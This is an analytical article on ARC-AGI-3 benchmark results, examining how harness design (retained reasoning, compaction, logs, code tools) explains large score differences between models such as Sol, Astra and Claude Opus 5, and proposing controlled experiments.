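ARC Prize found that even under the Standard harness, Astra wrote dense notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for operating two colored mechanisms. Sol had scored 7.8% under the same harness, so Astra did far better without special help with memory, and better notes may be one reason. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses.

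Some of the improvement from Sol to Astra may come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. Such training can't by itself explain why the same weights score so differently under two harnesses, but it could widen the gap if the model had practiced with its earlier reasoning visible.

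### What the comparison holds fixed

The two Astra columns use the same model, games, scoring and named effort levels. Neither condition should include a code interpreter, because ARC Prize's policy is to leave tools off and declare any exception. Their scores differ by between 36 and 81 points at all six effort levels, which is too large and consistent a gap to be chance, even with single runs.

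But the comparison changes the treatment of private reasoning and old messages at the same time. OpenAI's experiment with Sol did too, so neither experiment shows what each setting does alone.

Outsiders also can't see everything that differs between the two harnesses. OpenAI does not show ARC Prize the reasoning that its servers preserve, and neither organization has described what a compaction summary of one of these games contains. ARC Prize acknowledges in its paper that a model could be using its own tools behind the API, where a tester would not notice. Nothing suggests that Astra did so, but ARC Prize's policy of leaving tools off covers only what it controls.

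The comparison between Sol and Astra also depends on whether the Standard harness stayed the same from July to September. ARC Prize has not announced a change, and the two descriptions broadly agree, since in both the model sees its own visible notes but not its private reasoning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists no changes after April 14, but this is weak evidence because the changelog covers the software that runs the games, and the code that calls the models is a separate project.

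ARC Prize now says that notes carry forward "throughout the environment", meaning for the whole game, but OpenAI described a harness that deleted the oldest messages, which would include old notes. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a model could keep its notes by copying them into each new reply. If the harness did change, that could explain some of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, but the comparison of Astra under the two September harnesses would still be valid.

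### When a harness contains more than memory

A harness can also contain answers. To show this, the ARC Prize Foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. Less extreme harnesses contain hints about the games or strategies that worked on some of them. ARC Prize therefore keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard.

The foundation's main evidence against specialized harnesses comes from one built at Duke University. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes tr87 as a known game and bp35 as an unfamiliar one. The foundation concludes that gains on seen games don't carry over to unseen ones.

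The paper's account makes it doubtful that the harness helped on tr87 because it contained human knowledge of that game. The paper names three games that the harness builders worked with (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and says they had no access to the full public set at the time. Unless the builders knew tr87 in some other way, the harness helped greatly on one unfamiliar game, tr87, and not at all on another, bp35. That difference shows that the harness's strategy didn't suit every game, or that the model was too weak for bp35.

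The Duke group later published a more general design, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and tested its parts. *PRO-LONG* starts with ordinary coding agents, which can write files and run Python, and adds a log. Software records every board, action and outcome in the log, and the agent searches it with code. The prompt is about 30 lines long. The log contains only what the agent has already seen, planned and done, so it adds no outside facts about the games.

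On the public games, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it, over five runs of each. Even without the log, the agent could keep notes in files, and it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which retains reasoning and compacts earlier context into summaries. The log therefore restored details that the summaries and notes had left out.

When Fox and colleagues lowered the compaction threshold from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent without the log did worse, as one would expect if each summary loses something useful. The agent with the log scored 44.3%, about the same as before. The results at smaller limits come from single runs.

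The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show everything the player needs to know. In a maze game with two blocks to steer, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34% without it. In cd82 and sb26, two games where the board largely reveals the puzzle, the agent did well with or without the log. If the log had only encouraged more careful play, it should have helped in both kinds of game.

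The full gain depended on tools as well as memory. GPT-5.5 scored 27.2% with the log and only simple text search, 38.3% with Python added, and 41.2% with tools for writing and editing files as well. In the maze game, the agent wrote a program that simulated the two blocks and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. Such a program does part of the work outside the model, so the 17-point gain from the log reflects both better memory and more useful code.

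The agent without the log fell further behind when Fox and colleagues took the best of several runs on each game. This is evidence against the idea that the log only makes an already likely success more frequent, although five runs are too few to rule out rare successes without it.

The same design works much better with a stronger model. Anthropic's Fable 5, with up to 2,000 actions per game, averaged 97.4% across the public games when Fox and colleagues took the better of up to two runs. Since no game can score more than 100%, that average requires at least 35% on every game, including bp35, where Opus 4.6 had scored zero.

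### Near-perfect scores with Claude Opus 5

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% on the semi-private games at high effort. Several developers have since reported scores near 100% with the same model, all on the public games. NVIDIA connected the model to AVO, an agent system it had first used to write faster code for its chips. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. With Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions and scored 100.00.

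NVIDIA presents this in its headline as a rise from 30% to 100%, but warns in the text below against treating the difference as AVO's contribution. The games, effort setting and evaluation all differed, and NVIDIA did not test the memory separately from the rest of the system.

NVIDIA modeled parts of its interface on *VISTA* (2026), a harness whose October paper also reports tests on the 25 public games. According to NVIDIA, VISTA completed the same 183 levels with Opus 5 in 7,542 actions. The main version of VISTA shows the model pictures of the board, while AVO sends it text, so success doesn't seem to require either format.

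Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same result with a public harness based on the Duke design. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The score is the developer's own figure for its own product, but it is hard to believe that all these harnesses succeeded because of hidden answers, especially when anyone can inspect the code of one. The results show that Opus 5 *with memory and other support* can complete the public games. Nobody has reported how these systems do on the semi-private games, where tuning on the public ones would help less.

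A harness can also discard old messages and still do well. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes how the winner of the competition's first milestone used a small open model and repeatedly deleted the oldest messages. The winning team also represented the game as Python variables, which may have preserved some of the deleted information. The team found that its hand-designed tools made the model perform worse.

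### A neutral test or the product as people use it

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles problems nobody prepared it for. Its founders argue that people manage these games without training or instructions, so a generally intelligent system should not need special software either. A common interface also lets them compare companies' models fairly. If each developer chose its own harness, a higher score might reflect better engineering around the model or more human knowledge of the benchmark.

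On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the task. Under the Standard harness, the model is told that its reply will carry forward, and Astra's notes show that a model can make good use of this. Requiring visible notes also lets anyone who reads the replay see what the model remembered, whereas the reasoning that OpenAI's servers preserve is hidden.

OpenAI argues that the minimal harness was not neutral for its models. The company trains them to reason in private with their earlier reasoning still available, and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that deletes this reasoning tests a model under conditions it wasn't trained for and that customers of those products don't encounter. Models that do more of their thinking in visible replies would lose less from the deletion.

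The comparison with people also favors OpenAI here. ARC Prize's testing policy is meant to give people and machines the same procedure, but the human testers could remember what they had thought a minute earlier. They didn't have to work out the purpose of each key again from a list of their past moves. Retained reasoning gives a model roughly the same kind of memory. Compaction is harder to compare, because people also forget details and keep the gist, but they do it without a separate system that OpenAI can improve.

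The two sides partly agree. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every API customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it tolerable if they report the settings and costs. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize now does, follows from that position. The Standard score is better for comparing models under one set of rules, while the Provider Adapter score better predicts what a user of Astra will get.

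### Whether the missing memory hid an ability

The evidence from OpenAI's two settings favors the view that lost memory hid an ability the model already had. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the settings add no facts about the games and run no code. They return text that the model wrote, or a summary of what it has seen and done, so neither has an obvious way to supply reasoning that the model lacked. With these settings, Sol scored higher and used far fewer output tokens.

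The ability in question is a long-term one, such as working out a game's rules over hundreds of moves. However skilled a model is, if it can't see the earlier boards and conclusions, it has to explore again to recover a rule that the current board doesn't reveal. Keeping them is a process change, because each call can start from what earlier calls worked out, just as a written step lets the next forward pass start from a result. It is also partly a system extension, because software outside the network stores the text and decides when to summarize it, but the software contributes much less by storing a conclusion than the model does by reaching it.

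Selection may still contribute under the Standard harness. If Astra can write down everything it needs but often doesn't, a better instruction about notes might close much of the gap without either setting.

Memory also doesn't explain every failure. For an earlier study, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff examined 160 replays with the help of coding agents. GPT-5.5 would name the right idea, then move between comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong without settling on anything, which looks like a failure to retain its conclusions. In a game called ka59, however, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. Its attempts at the second level relied on the same mistake, which a better memory would also have preserved.

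The most useful missing experiment is simple. OpenAI reported two of the four combinations of its settings on the public games:

| | Old messages deleted | Old messages summarized |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning discarded | 13.3% | Not reported |
| Private reasoning retained | Not reported | 38.3% |

Testing the other two combinations of settings, with several runs of each, would show whether one setting accounts for most of the difference or whether the effect of each depends on the other. Running the Standard harness with a much longer history would show how much deleting old boards lowered the score. Another run could keep the Standard harness and tell the model to record every rule it has inferred and every plan it has not finished. If the score then approached the Provider Adapter's, the model could already have preserved what it needed in its own notes.

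Two further controls would test whether the content of the preserved text matters. One would replace a model's retained reasoning with equally long reasoning from a different game, which should remove the benefit if the model is using what it learned. The other would have a weaker model write the compaction summaries. If Astra's score stayed about the same, the summaries probably do little more than store information. If it fell sharply, condensing the history is a substantial part of solving the game. Only OpenAI can run the first control on Astra, because nobody else can see or edit its private reasoning. With an open model, any laboratory could run all of these tests.
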